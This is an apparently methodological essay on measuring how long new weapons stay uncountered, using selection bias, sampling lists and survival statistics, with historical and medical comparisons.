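By this measure the defense was stronger in the earlier period than in the later one. Fearon cut the series at the French Revolutionary Wars and the First World War because those wars had surprised observers at the time. The pattern stayed essentially the same when he moved the revolutionary wars into the earlier period and Napoleon's wars into the later one.

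Two coders are much more likely to agree on how long a war lasted than on which side technology favored, but they may still disagree about what the length means. Van Evera and Fearon similarly agreed that armies shrank after 1815 but drew opposite conclusions about those decades. Van Evera's doctoral dissertation, as Fearon describes it, argued that conservative governments had restored the power of the defense by giving up mass armies. Fearon replied that if governments still knew how to raise mass armies, keeping small ones would give a large advantage to whoever attacked first with a big one.

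Nilsson (2012), in *Offense–Defense Balance, War Duration, and the Security Dilemma*, casts further doubt on using war length. A statistical analysis of wars from 1817 to 1992 went against the theory's prediction that offensive advantage shortens wars. If it does not reliably do so, a short war is poor evidence of offensive advantage. But such a test needs its own coding of the balance, so a negative result could come from bad coding as easily as from a bad theory. Fearon concedes that an invention can make decisive victory more likely for attackers and defenders alike, which would shorten wars without changing the relative value of attacking.

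Fearon's method is also too coarse to date a vulnerability window. It needs enough wars in each period to give a fair sample, and he says it cannot track changes from year to year or even decade to decade. His later period has four wars between great powers in 99 years. At best, war length can show whether a claimed window of half a century or more fits the wars fought during it.

*Attack and Conquer?* (Adams 2003) is more useful as a model for recording judgments. It covers great powers and nuclear states from 1800 to 1997 and concludes that technology is a significant predictor of attack and conquest. That conclusion depends on how Adams classified the technology of each period, but the article came with a codebook and a data set, so a skeptic can change the entries that seem wrong and run the analysis again.

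### The coding sheet

A codebook contains the rules, with a worked example for each and an explanation of how to handle awkward cases. The researcher should try it out on a few weapons that will not be in the final study, since the first version nearly always has gaps. Each coder then fills in one sheet for every case:

| Entry | What the coder writes |
|---|---|
| Weapon, defender and target | The definitions, copied from the codebook |
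| Start dates | The earliest, latest and best-supported year for each start rule |
| End dates | The same three years for each test of effectiveness, or "open" with the year of coding |
| Sources | Author and page for every date, and the earlier work that the author relied on |
| Type of evidence | Counts of attacks, a document from the time, or a later historian's judgment |
| Belief at the time | What attackers and defenders thought, with the date of each document |
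| Doubts | Anything that made a choice difficult |
| Coder | Name, date of coding, and what the coder already knew about the case |

Coders should finish every sheet before discussing any of them, and the researcher should calculate agreement from these first answers. After a discussion the coders will agree on nearly everything, if only because some will defer to a senior or more insistent colleague. They should correct plain mistakes, such as a misread year, and record each correction. If they still read the evidence differently, the researcher should keep both dates in the table.

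The range for a lag has to reflect disagreement about both the start and end dates. The shortest possible lag runs from the latest start to the earliest end, and the longest from the earliest start to the latest end. Suppose one coder dates a window from 1931 to 1941 and another from 1934 to 1944. Both get a lag of ten years, although they differ by three years on each date. The lag could be anywhere from 7 years (1934 to 1941) to 13 years (1931 to 1944), so the entry should read "10 years, range 7 to 13".

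A range like this should cover only disagreements under the same rule, so lags measured from fielding and lags measured from first combat use stay in separate columns. Authorities on the gunpowder period fall into two camps, and few defend anything in between, so its entry should read "about 75 or about 198 years, depending on the authority". If coders cannot agree whether a window has closed, the entry should give the lag to the disputed end date and the minimum length of the window if it is still open. An entry for short-range ballistic missiles could read "47 years if the Patriot worked in 1991, at least 47 if it did not".

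## Choosing cases without favoring the famous ones

Two coders may agree on every date and still produce a misleading average, because the weapons they dated may be unrepresentative. Selection bias is error caused by systematic differences between the cases in a study and those outside it. Collier and Mahoney (1996) note in *Insights and Pitfalls* that it can come from the design of a study or from processes in the world itself. A researcher who dates only the weapons in popular histories introduces this bias, and even one who reads everything can't eliminate it, because nobody wrote about certain weapons.

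### How windows go missing

| What happens | Example | Effect on the average lag |
|---|---|---|
| Defenders counter a weapon almost at once, and writers forget it | Germany's acoustic torpedo of September 1943, which steered toward the noise of a ship's propellers; within weeks Allied escorts were towing noisemakers | Too high, because short lags are missing |
| Long or dramatic windows attract historians | The atomic bomb | Too high, because short and dull cases are missing |
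| No enemy attacks while the window is open | HMS Warrior, a British armored warship of 1861 that the guns of the day could hardly damage, and that never fought a battle | Usually too high, because a short window leaves less time for a war to start |
| A state keeps its capability secret | Britain's reading of German Enigma ciphers, which Germany did not discover during the war and the public learned about only in the 1970s | Too low, because victims who do not know about a threat cannot counter it |
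| Writers retell stories that end in a successful defense | Radar and the Battle of Britain | Too low, because windows that never closed are missing |

Each of these tendencies has exceptions. The V-1 had a short window but is famous because it fell on London. Secrecy can also hide short windows, since a state that learns of a secret weapon from spies may counter it without telling anyone. Secrecy would have kept codebreaking, though not a weapon in the ordinary sense, out of a table compiled in 1970, just as it would have kept the F-117 out of one compiled in 1987.

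The effect on the average depends on how many short and long windows are missing. Suppose ten windows opened in some period. Six lasted one year, two lasted ten years and two lasted forty, so the true mean is 10.6 years. If researchers miss three of the one-year windows and both of the forty-year ones, the mean of the rest is 4.6 years. If they miss five of the one-year windows and only one of the forty-year ones, it is about 15. Nobody can count the missing windows using sources that omit them, so a researcher who relies on well-known cases cannot tell whether the average is too high or too low.

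### What fame does to an average

If historians study long windows more often than short ones, the average length of the studied cases will be too high. Suppose 80 percent of windows last one year and 20 percent last ten, so the true mean is 2.8 years. Suppose also that historians are ten times as likely to study a ten-year window as a one-year window. Out of a hundred windows, the 80 short ones have a combined weight of 80 and the 20 long ones a combined weight of 200. Long windows then make up 200/280, or 71 percent, of the studied cases, and the mean length of the studied cases is about 7.4 years.

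Whenever a window's chance of entering a study rises in proportion to its length, the mean among the studied cases is

μ* = μ + σ²/μ

where μ is the true mean and σ² is the variance, the average squared distance from the mean. In the example the variance is 12.96, and 2.8 + 12.96/2.8 is again about 7.4. If every window had the same length, the variance would be zero and fame would not distort the average. The more the lags vary, the larger the error.

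Third Bit's *The Inspector's Paradox* (2026) explains the formula with buses. A passenger who reaches a stop at a random moment is more likely to arrive during a long gap than a short one, because long gaps take up more of the day. If buses come entirely at random, ten minutes apart on average, the passenger waits ten minutes on average, not the five most people would guess. The mathematical survey *Size Bias for One and All* (2013) opens with the same puzzle, the "waiting time paradox". A researcher who picks a year, say 1950, and lists every weapon that had no effective defense then will get a sample with the same bias, because a ten-year window is ten times as likely as a one-year window to include the chosen year.

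Choosing windows in which a war started favors long windows in much the same way. If wars start at random, once every twenty years on average, the chance that one starts is about 5 percent during a one-year window and about 39 percent during a ten-year window. With the same mix of windows, nearly nine in ten would close without a war, and those in which a war started would average about 7 years. The real bias may be smaller. A state may start a war because it sees its advantage running out, which would put some short windows in the record.

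Nobody knows how strongly fame depends on length. The table repeats the calculation for several possibilities.

| How the chance of study rises with length | Long windows as a share of studied cases | Mean lag among studied cases |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 20% | 2.8 years |
| With the square root of length | 44% | 5.0 years |
| In proportion to length | 71% | 7.4 years |
| With the square of length | 96% | 9.7 years |

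If a case's chance of being studied were exactly proportional to the length of its window, a researcher could undo the bias by taking the harmonic mean, which is the number of cases divided by the sum of 1/length. For example, two studied windows of one year and five of ten years have an ordinary mean of 7.4 years. Their harmonic mean is 7/(2 + 0.5), or 2.8 years, which is the true mean. But nobody can check the assumption of proportionality from the studied cases alone. The correction also cannot recover the weapons that met a ready defense, because a window of zero length has no chance of being studied.

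### How published studies chose their cases

Brow explained why he picked each of his three cases. He found radar "compelling" because Britain's lead over Germany was unexpected, called the atomic bomb a "stimulating" case, and chose stealth primarily because its advantage had lasted so long. He then asked whether a new American strategy should expect the same longevity. His three cases lasted nine months, four years and about eighteen years, an average of 7.6 years. Without stealth, the average is 2.4 years, so including a case he chose primarily for its length roughly triples the average.

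Brow asked how long an advantage lasts once a state has it, so he had a good reason to leave out research programs that produced nothing. A budget planner deciding whether to spend $18 billion needs to count those programs too. If half of all such programs fail, the average advantage per program is half the average advantage per successful program.

The Historical Evaluation and Research Organization's list of 18 great advances in killing power has a similar limit. It probably includes few weapons that defenders neutralized early, so it suits a study of how armies learn to use successful weapons better than a study of how long defenders take to counter new ones. Venable and Abercrombie supported their rule with the bomber, but the intercontinental missile would have counted against it.

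Gisselquist reports in *Paired Comparison and Theory Development* that social scientists commonly admit to picking cases for practical reasons and building the comparison afterward. Choosing for convenience may not bias a lag in any particular direction, but it usually means choosing weapons with published records in a language the researcher reads, which favors recent wars and the states that won them.

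### Geddes on choosing cases by their outcome

Geddes (1990), in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, argued against choosing cases by their outcome, known as selecting on the dependent variable. A scholar who studies only fast-growing countries and finds that they share some feature may conclude that it causes growth, but slow-growing countries may have it too.

Her main example was the claim that repressing labor unions helps poor countries grow. Scholars had based it on successes, usually Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico, all of which controlled their workers tightly. Geddes scored developing countries from 1 to 4 on labor repression, using US government human rights reports, and compared the scores with growth in output per person from 1960 to 1982. Across this larger set, repression accounted for only 7 percent of the variation in growth, and the relationship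 was slightly negative. The evidence for the claim disappeared when she included slow-growing countries, though she did not claim to have disproved the theory, since her test had no control variables.

A researcher who looked only at the longest windows could easily repeat the mistake by concluding that secrecy lengthens them. Suppose attackers kept the weapon secret until its first use in four of the five longest windows and in 12 of the 15 shorter ones. The share is 80 percent in both groups, so secrecy does not explain the difference in length.

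Geddes also showed that a researcher can select on the outcome without meaning to. Among East Asian countries alone, repression seemed to explain 56 percent of the variation in growth. But East Asia grew by an average of 5.2 percent a year and Africa by 1.0 percent, so choosing the region amounted to choosing fast growth. A sample of every weapon from the Second World War could have the same problem, because governments spent enormous sums on countermeasures and tested them in battle every day, so lags may be much shorter than in peacetime.

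The choice of end year can also bias a study. The economist Albert Hirschman ended his history of inflation in Chile in 1961, after two years in which prices rose by only 5 and 10 percent, and suggested that countries eventually learn to control inflation. Geddes extended the series to 1972 and found no sign that Chile had learned. Studies of Ukraine's defense against Shahed drones run the same risk. One that ended in March 2026, when defenders stopped 90 percent of the drones, would have missed the fall to 75 percent that October.

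Selecting on the outcome can also hide a real cause. Collier and Mahoney illustrate this with invented data in which the outcome rises by 0.77 for each unit of the cause. When they keep only the cases with high outcomes, the slope falls to 0.18. Cases with a weak cause stay in the sample only if something else raised their outcome, so the cause appears to matter less than it does. If expensive counters do lengthen windows, a researcher who studies only windows of more than ten years will still find some cheap counters, delayed by a budget dispute or a long peace, and will probably underestimate the effect of cost. Selecting on the cause does not have this effect as long as the relationship is linear, so a researcher could safely choose weapons by the cost of their counters.

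### What a single case is good for

Many historians and political scientists deliberately choose one case and study it in depth. Bennett and Elman (2006), in *Qualitative Research*, defend this practice for tracing how one event led to the next. A single document from the case can sometimes support one explanation and rule out the others. Because the researcher does not infer the cause by comparing outcomes across cases, selection bias does not affect such a study in the same way.

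For the V-1, for example, the weekly figures and Hill's despatch show what changed after the guns moved to the coast, and that evidence is equally good whether or not the V-1 was a typical weapon. Bennett and Elman add that the account should begin at a sensible point and have no gaps, and that the researcher should fairly test the rival explanations, which here include the new fuse, the new radar and the weather.

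The same study cannot show how long windows usually last. Bennett and Elman agree that scholars who generalize from a few badly chosen cases can overstate a relationship or even get its direction wrong. Geddes thinks that studies of cases chosen by outcome are ideal for working out how something happened and for suggesting causes, but that they cannot test those causes by themselves. Bennett and Elman think that evidence from inside a case can sometimes do so. The dispute matters for explaining why a particular window closed, but hardly matters for estimating an average lag, because neither side claims that one deliberately chosen case can supply an average.

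### Drawing up a sampling list

A sampling list names every case that could enter the study, regardless of how each one turned out. In their guide to case studies, George and Bennett advise researchers to begin by identifying the whole class of events their cases belong to.

1. **Define the class.** One workable definition is every new weapon type that a great power fielded between 1900 and 1970. Ending in 1970 gives each window more than fifty years in which to close. Take the list of great powers from someone who compiled it for another purpose.
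2. **Find sources that do not depend on fame.** Annual catalogs such as *Jane's Fighting Ships*, army equipment tables and procurement budgets include weapons that no historian found interesting. They do not include everything, so use more than one, and add catalogs in other languages.
3. **Write the inclusion rules before reading how anything ended.** State how many weapons a force must have before the type counts, and apply the rule for splitting weapons to improved models. One person should draw up the list and others should date the windows.
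4. **Use the whole list, or draw from it at random.** If there are too many weapons, divide them by decade and by land, sea and air, and draw some from each group by random number. Keep the numbers so that others can check the draw.
5. **Keep the failures and non-events.** A weapon that met a ready defense stays in with an exposure of zero. A weapon that nobody used stays in as "untested". One that never worked also keeps its row, although it belongs in the average only if the question is what a new weapon program achieves.
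6. **Report the losses.** Give the number of weapons on the list, in the draw and in the final table, with the reason for each one that dropped out.

Random selection works badly for very small studies. Collier and Mahoney warn that it can create as many problems as it solves when there are only a few cases. In the population with a mean of 2.8 years, a random sample of three weapons has a 51 percent chance of containing no long window. The sample mean is one year in that case and at least four years otherwise, so no sample of three has a mean close to 2.8. With thirty weapons, the sample mean would typically be off by about 0.7 years. A researcher who has time for only three weapons should study how their windows closed and not publish an average.

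Some weapons on the list will have too few surviving records to date their lags. Suppose a researcher draws 30 weapons, can date the lags of 24, and finds that those 24 have a mean lag of 3 years. If the other six all had a lag of zero, the mean for all 30 would be 2.4 years. If they all had a lag of 15 years, it would be 5.4. Reporting both figures shows how much the missing cases could matter, whereas dropping the six without comment assumes that their mean lag is also 3 years.

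The researcher can also use the list to check whether better-known weapons have longer lags, by counting how many books a large library holds on each weapon and comparing the best-known third with the least-known third. If the famous weapons have much longer lags, averages from earlier studies of famous weapons are probably too high.

Even a good list has gaps. It will omit capabilities that are still secret, so the study needs an update when archives open. A rule based on fielding also omits weapons that defenders stopped before they were ready. Germany built a giant gun, the V-3, near Calais to shell London, but Allied bombing wrecked the site before it could fire at the city. The V-3 is far less well known than the V-1 or the V-2. Finding such cases requires a separate list of development programs, which is harder to compile because governments often destroy or hide records of abandoned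 projects.

### How AI Impacts looked for sudden jumps

Researchers have faced the same problem in studying how often technology jumps ahead of its trend. AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, spent several years on the question to get a baseline for AI. According to its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, the group collected around ninety suggested cases by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty, talking to people and searching Google Images for abrupt graphs.

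The researchers then looked for historical data on a measurable feature of each suggestion, such as the pounds of cotton that one person could clean in a day. They estimated the past rate of progress and calculated how many years early each new record came compared with that trend. In their example, a measure stands at 600 units and has been rising by 2 a year. Five years later a new invention takes it to 800. That is 100 years of progress at the old rate in 5 years, so the jump is 95 years. They called a jump of 10 years or more substantial and one of 100 years or more large. They also judged whether each jump was "robust", meaning a clear departure from a well-established trend.

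AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) covers 38 trends in about 21 areas. Twenty had at least one substantial jump, and 12 of those (32 percent of all 38) had one that was both large and robust. Nuclear weapons made about 7,000 years of progress at once in energy released per weight of explosive. But they were not clearly more cost-effective than ordinary explosives, so whether the bomb counts as a jump depends on the measure.

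AI Impacts said it had followed no formal procedure for choosing cases. It had looked for jumps, so its set was probably skewed heavily toward them. It had also preferred topics with easily found data and left about fifty suggestions unfinished or untouched. It therefore offered its results only as a loose upper bound on how often jumps occur in similar trends. A collection of famous windows does not give even an upper bound on the average lag, because it may be missing secret weapons and windows that never closed.

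Scarce data can also affect the measurement itself. AI Impacts included the *Great Eastern*, a British steamship of 1858 (Grace 2020). AI Impacts had no complete record of the largest earlier ships, so it compared the *Great Eastern* with the Royal Navy's battleships. The ship was about 400 years ahead of the trend if ship sizes had been growing exponentially, but only 11 or 13 years ahead if their growth had been accelerating along a steeper curve.

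A researcher studying vulnerability windows can borrow several practices from AI Impacts, which applied one formula to every trend, published the suggestions it had not used, and reported the trends where nothing unusual had happened. Breech-loading rifles, for example, do not seem to have brought a jump in firing rate, because other guns were already about as fast. It would be better not to take suggestions from the public, though, since people suggest what they have heard of.

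*A prior for technological discontinuities*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, used a more neutral sample of fifty technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology, whose editors were probably not thinking about sudden jumps. Its writer judged that 19 had jumped, 13 might have and 18 probably had not. He called 12 of the jumps "big", or 24 percent of the fifty. He acknowledged that Wikipedia's editors may favor technologies that are well known or come from the English-speaking world, and that his own interest in jumps may have led him to see too many.

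He estimated that about a third of his big jumps would survive a closer investigation, which would leave 4 technologies in 50, or 8 percent. That is a quarter of AI Impacts' 32 percent, but the gap is weak evidence of selection bias because he based the one-third on AI Impacts' figure. The overlap between the two lists is better evidence. A member of the AI Impacts team replied that the group had investigated eight of the fifty technologies. The essay had rated seven of them as plausibly big jumps, but AI Impacts had confirmed only three. Seven cases are too few for a reliable rate, but they suggest that each entry on a neutral list still needs careful measurement.

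## Averaging and comparing the lags

A researcher can't simply average the lags, even with a list of weapons that weren't chosen for their fame and dates that a second coder has reproduced. Some windows will still be open, and an open window has no lag yet. In a hypothetical set of eight windows, for example, six closed after 0.3, 1, 2, 3, 5 and 12 years, and two are still open after 30 and 80 years.

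### Open cases

The simplest method, dropping the two open windows and averaging the rest, gives 3.9 years, which is too low because it leaves out the two longest windows in the set. The same will happen in most real sets, since the windows that defenders find hardest to close are the most likely to still be open when the researcher counts.

Counting the open windows at their present ages raises the average to 16.7 years. This is a minimum, and it will reach 16.9 next year if nothing changes. It is also not typical of the set, because no window lasted between 12 and 30 years.

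Real data can contain far more open cases than this. The RAND Corporation, an American policy research organization, studied software flaws that attackers could exploit before the public knew of them. Each flaw creates a vulnerability window that ends when someone discloses or repairs it. Federal Times' *New study on software vulnerabilities could be resource for policymakers* (2017) reports that RAND had more than 200 flaws from 2002 to 2016, that 40 percent were still unknown to the public, and that the average life expectancy was 6.9 years. The average for only the publicly known flaws would probably have been much shorter.

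The lifespans behind RAND's average varied widely. About a quarter of the exploits (programs that take advantage of such flaws) lasted less than 18 months and about a quarter lasted a decade or longer, according to The Intercept (2017). This is roughly what one would expect if every flaw had the same chance of ending each year. With a mean of 6.9 years, a quarter would then end within 2 years, half within 4.8, and a quarter would last beyond 9.6, so most would end well before the average age. Ablon (2017) cautioned in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, her slides on the study, that the results generalize only to similar datasets.

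### The Kaplan-Meier estimate

Medical researchers have the same problem with patients who are still alive when a study ends. They usually handle it with the Kaplan-Meier method, which breaks a long period of survival into short steps. *Methods to Analyse Time-to-Event Data* gives the example of a patient in intensive care. The chance of surviving three days is the chance of surviving the first day, times the chance that someone who survived the first day survives the second, times the chance that someone who survived the second survives the third.

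For vulnerability windows, "surviving" means staying open. The estimate changes only when a window closes, and at each closing time t<sub>j</sub> it becomes

S(t<sub>j</sub>) = S(t<sub>j−1</sub>) × (1 − d<sub>j</sub>/n<sub>j</sub>)

Here S is the estimated share of windows still open, n<sub>j</sub> is the number that the researcher knows were open just before t<sub>j</sub>, and d<sub>j</sub> is the number that closed then. The share starts at 1. For the eight invented windows the steps are these:

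| Years after opening | Open just before | Closed then | Share of those that stayed open | Estimated share still open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 8 | 1 | 7/8 | 87.5% |
| 1 | 7 | 1 | 6/7 | 75% |
| 2 | 6 | 1 | 5/6 | 62.5% |
| 3 | 5 | 1 | 4/5 | 50% |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 3/4 | 37.5% |
| 12 | 3 | 1 | 2/3 | 25% |

The median lag, the time by which half the windows have closed, is 3 years here. The estimated share still open stays at exactly one half until year 5, so any figure from 3 to 5 fits the data equally well, and by convention researchers report the earliest. After year 12 the estimate stays at 25 percent, so it can't be used to predict when the last two windows will close.

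An open window contributes only to the second column. One that has been open for 30 years is evidence only about those 30 years. In this set both open windows have outlasted every closed one, so simple counting would give the same answer. The method makes more difference when an open window is young. Suppose the researcher adds a ninth window that opened eighteen months ago and is still open. It is counted at 0.3 years and at 1 year, then drops out before the closure at 2 years. The estimated share still open is then 52 percent at year 3 and 39 percent at year 5. Because there are so few cases, this one addition moves the median from 3 years to 5.

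The median is still much steadier than the mean. Dropping the two open windows cuts the mean from at least 16.7 years to 3.9, but the median only from 3 years to 2.5. Clark, Bradburn and colleagues (2003) write in *Survival Analysis Part I* that researchers seldom use the mean because survival data are skewed, with many early events and a few very late ones.

The median, however, does not show how long the longest windows last. It would still be 3 years if the two open windows had lasted three centuries. A government worried about long windows needs to know what share are still open after a fixed time, which in this set is 37.5 percent after ten years and 25 percent after twenty. It can also calculate how many of the first 30 years a window stays open on average. This average counts every longer window as 30 years. It is 10.4 years here, and it does not depend on when the open windows finally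 close.

### When a long window is likely to close

The hazard is the rate at which windows close among those still open. In their first five years, the eight windows were open for a combined 26.3 years and five of them closed, a rate of about 19 closures per hundred years open. After year 5, the remaining three were open for a combined 107 years and one closed, a rate of about one per hundred.

In this set, a new window is far more likely to close in the coming year than one that has already lasted a decade. Defenders may have lost interest in the old problems. But the closure rate would also fall over time if each weapon had a constant chance of being countered and some were much harder to counter than others, because the easy ones would be countered early and the hard ones would remain. Eight dates are too few to distinguish these explanations. Either way, an analyst who sees a window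 that has been open for twenty years should not expect it to close within three more years because the median is three.

### What the method assumes

Kaplan-Meier works only if the reason a case drops out of observation is unrelated to what would have happened next. Clark and colleagues give the example of patients who leave a trial because they are getting worse, which makes the remaining patients look healthier than the whole group.

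Data on weapons can easily violate this assumption. Under a strict test, the V-1 and V-2 windows for London were both still open when the attacks stopped. The method assumes that each was as likely to close as any other window still open at that age. But the gunners were improving every week and would probably soon have met the test against the V-1, whereas nobody had a workable way to stop the V-2. A few such cases make little difference in a long list, but in a short one the researcher should report the median twice, once as if the doubtful windows had closed the day after they were last observed and once as if they had never closed.

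The window's end can also be uncertain in other ways. If a defense already works when researchers first have good data, the lag has a maximum but no firm minimum, and statisticians call the case left-censored. For example, Ukraine had an effective counter to the propeller-driven Shahed at most 23 months after the start date. If a defense fails in one war and works in the next, it became effective sometime between them, and the case is interval-censored. A researcher who thinks the Patriot failed in 1991 and worked in 2023 should record the short-range ballistic missile's lag as between 47 and 79 years. Recording it as 79 would count all the years between the wars as time defenders needed.

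### How little eight cases can settle

Even if the eight windows were a random sample, their median would be a poor estimate of the median of all windows. Each window would have an even chance of being longer than the true median. The true median is below the second-shortest window only if at most one of the eight is shorter than the median, which has probability (1 + 8)/256. It is equally likely to be above the second-longest. The range from the second-shortest window to the second-longest therefore covers the true median with probability 1 − 18/256, or about 93 percent.

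In the invented set, that range runs from 1 year to more than 30. The range from the third value to the sixth is narrower, at 2 to 12 years, but it covers the true median only about 71 percent of the time. With thirty windows, the range from the tenth value to the twenty-first would cover it nearly 96 percent of the time.

Comparing two groups of windows is harder still. Suppose four of the eight opened in war and four in peace, and every wartime window was shorter than every peacetime one. There are 70 ways to choose the four wartime windows, so a perfect split in either direction would occur by chance about 3 percent of the time. If just one wartime window outlasted one peacetime window, the chance of a split at least that uneven would be about 6 percent, and many researchers would no longer call the difference established.

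A lung cancer trial that Clark and colleagues analyze shows how large a sample a more reliable comparison needs. It had 164 patients, and nobody will ever have that many comparable weapons. Half of the patients who received only radiotherapy had relapsed by 232 days, against 402 days for those who also received chemotherapy. The logrank test compares the number of relapses in each group with the number expected if the treatments did not differ. The radiotherapy group had 70 relapses where about 53 were expected, and the group that also received chemotherapy had 54 where about 71 were expected. Chance would produce a gap that large less than once in 500 trials.

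### Averages that agree by accident

When several studies reach the same average, readers naturally trust it more. Medical research has a famous example of why they should look further. Doctors and officials often say that research takes 17 years to reach clinical practice. Morris, Wooding and Grant (2011), in *The answer is 17 years, what is the question*, reviewed 23 papers on such delays and found that few were comparable. Three of the sources had arrived at 17 in different ways:

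| Source | Clock starts | Clock stops | Where the 17 comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balas and Boren (2000) | Original research | Use in practice | A sum of average delays from separate studies |
| Grant and colleagues (2003) | Earliest of four generations of papers on the care of newborns | Most recent paper | The middle of five results: 13, 17, 17, 17 and 21 years |
| Wratschko (2009) | Discovery of a drug | Sale | The top of a range that starts at 10 years |

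The same figure is a maximum in one source and an average in another, so their agreement is not evidence that any of them is right. Morris and colleagues suspected that the estimates might converge for some reason other than coincidence. Long delays are hard to measure because citation indexes, records and memories go back only so far, and this may cap every estimate. Historians of weapons face similar limits where archives are thin or still closed.

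They also found that adding up stages carries an error in any one of them into the total. One study that Balas and Boren used put its stage at anywhere from 6 to 13 years. Allowing for that range, their total could be as high as 23 years instead of 17. A researcher who adds separate estimates for development, production and training to get a weapon's lag runs the same risk.

Thomson, Zimmermann and Montesanti (2025), in *Does the “17-year gap” tell the right story about implementation science?*, revisited Balas and Boren's article, which other papers had cited 2,237 times by April 2025. In one of the article's calculations, the share of clinicians using a proven practice rose by an average of 3.2 percentage points a year across nine clinical areas, so it would take 15.6 years to reach 50 percent. That figure depends heavily on the 50 percent threshold. At the same pace, reaching 25 percent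 would take about 8 years and reaching 75 percent about 23.

Dividing by an average rate also gives a shorter lag than averaging the lags themselves. If one practice spreads among clinicians at 6.4 percentage points a year and another at 1.6, the average rate is 4, which implies 12.5 years to reach half of clinicians. The two practices take 7.8 and 31.3 years, an average of 19.5. Converting the average rate of improvement in interception rates into a lag would underestimate the average lag in the same way.

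Later work has not settled on a new number. *So what?*, a review of the same field, reports that Khan and colleagues measured five cancer-control practices and found delays of 13 to 21 years, averaging 15. *Surgical implementation gap*, which examined how surgical trials affected practice in England, offered "no such simple message" as 17 years. It found that surgeons and committees weighed each trial against other evidence and often had plausible reasons for not following it. *Does It Really Take 17 Years for Clinical Trial Results to Reach Clinical Practice?* (Alper, Dehnbostel and colleagues, April 2026) sets out a plan to test the 17-year claim.

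The best remedy so far is to decide which dates to collect before starting. Hanney, Castle-Clarke and colleagues (2015), in *How long does biomedical research take?*, cut nearly 200 possible milestones down to 11, such as a funding proposal, the recruitment of the first patient and the approval of a drug. Each had to have a clear date, mark an important point and be available from ordinary records. Two studies that cover different parts of the process can then be compared over the part they share. The six start dates and the several end dates for a weapon serve the same purpose.

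### Seventeen months instead of seventeen years

Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the new coronavirus in January 2020. Five months later, in *From COVID-19 research to vaccine application*, Hanney, Wooding and colleagues (2020) asked why a vaccine might take 17 months when medical research supposedly takes 17 years. They attributed the possible difference to more money, parallel stages of work, greater acceptance of risk and better procedures. They also said researchers could adapt vaccine technologies already developed for other diseases.

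The American company Moderna began testing its vaccine in people two months after the sequence appeared, and at first skipped one stage of animal testing. At Oxford's Jenner Institute, Sarah Gilbert's team obtained ethical approval for a human trial while the animal research was still under way. COVID-19 research also got top priority for funding and approval. Britain authorized its first vaccine on 2 December 2020, less than eleven months after the sequence appeared, which was shorter than the 17 months.

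The two lags differ partly because the 17 years are counted from the start of research and the 17 months from the appearance of a particular virus. Gilbert's team had already worked on a vaccine for MERS, a related disease, and Hanney and colleagues (2020) point out that her research goes back well before January 2020. They call finding the start of the relevant research "always problematic". If the lag for COVID-19 vaccines were counted from the earlier coronavirus work, it would be several years longer.

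The two figures also differ because the 17 years are meant as an average over many treatments, while the COVID-19 figure is the time to the first success among many attempts. By April 2020 teams were actively developing 78 candidate vaccines, although about nine in ten candidates normally fail. If each had an independent one-in-ten chance of success, ten candidates would have a 65 percent chance of producing at least one vaccine, and 78 would be almost certain to. The chances were not independent, because many teams targeted the same part of the virus, but the fastest of many attempts will usually finish well before the average one.

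### War and peace

Countries under attack shorten their lags in similar ways. Britain tried several counters to the V-1 at once, used a radar and a fuse that were already in development, and moved its guns without testing the move first. A peacetime air force facing a rumored weapon would have had less money, no daily results to learn from, and good reasons to test first.

Wartime lags also look shorter than they are, because some windows are still open when the war ends. Suppose new weapons appear at a steady rate through a six-year war, and half of all windows last one year and half last five, for a true average of three years. Five-sixths of the one-year windows close before the war ends, but only one-sixth of the five-year windows do. The windows that both opened and closed during the war therefore average about 1.7 years. The table should list the rest as open on the day the war ended.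 Because defenders usually relax in peacetime, anything that happens to those windows later should go in a separate column.

Measuring lags in years of fighting instead of calendar years can reverse their ranking. For example, an army might field a weapon in peacetime and first use it twenty years later, when the enemy needs one year of war to counter it. The lag is 21 calendar years but only one year of fighting. Another weapon that appears in the middle of a war and takes two years to counter has a lag of two years by either measure, which is shorter than the first weapon's lag in calendar years but longer in years of fighting.

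Stealth aircraft show how much calendar time and time in combat can differ. The F-117 was fielded in 1983, 19 years before Brow's doubtful end date of 2002, but the sustained bombing campaigns that gave defenders a chance to study it, over Iraq in 1991 and Serbia in 1999, lasted about four months in all. Calendar time is the right measure of how long a country was exposed, but time in combat is better for judging how fast defenders learn, because they learn mostly from attacks. A researcher should record both, and count the attacks where the records allow it.

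### Slower weapons

Comparing eras requires knowing whether the pace of military development has changed. Alach (2008), in *Slowing Military Change*, argues that it has slowed. To test the common belief that military technology was changing faster than ever, he examined how long each new type of American fighter, Soviet or Russian tank, and cruiser took and how much it improved on the last.

The fighters give the clearest trend:

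| Fighter | First concept or requirement | In service | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-26 | 1931 | 1933 | 2 |
| P-40 | 1937 | 1940 | 3 |
| P-51 | 1940 | 1942 | 2 |
| F-86 | 1944 | 1949 | 5 |
| F-104 | 1952 | 1956 | 4 |
| F-4 | 1953 | 1961 | 8 |
| F-15 | 1965 | 1975 | 10 |
| F-16 | 1972 | 1979 | 7 |
| F-22 | 1981 | 2005 | 24 |

Performance gains shrank as well. The top speed of American fighters almost tripled between 1945 and 1956, from 720 to 2,125 kilometers an hour, while the F-16 was slower than the F-15 that preceded it. Alach left other Second World War designs out of his survey to avoid accusations of comparing wartime with peacetime development, but he kept the P-51 to contrast it with the F-22. He responded to the objection that the P-51 was a rushed wartime project and a much simpler machine by arguing that this explains the difference but does not remove it.

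His reply is fair if the question is whether development has slowed. It is less useful for predicting how long the next fighter will take, because that depends on which explanation is right. The most extreme figure also comes from a single aircraft, the F-22. Without it, development times for the postwar programs rise from 4 or 5 years to between 7 and 10, a real but much smaller increase.

For tanks, the trend depends on the measure. The time from prototype to service stayed between one and five years from the T-54 of 1946 to the T-90 of 1988, with no clear trend. The gaps between successive prototypes grew from 5 years (T-62 to T-64, and again T-64 to T-72) to 9 and then 12. Alach set aside the earlier gap of 11 years between the T-54 and T-55 as an anomaly. When he wrote, twenty years had passed since the T-90's prototype without a new Russian tank in service, so the latest gap had not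 yet ended. The four completed gaps he kept average 7.8 years, and including the unfinished one raises the average to at least 10.2.

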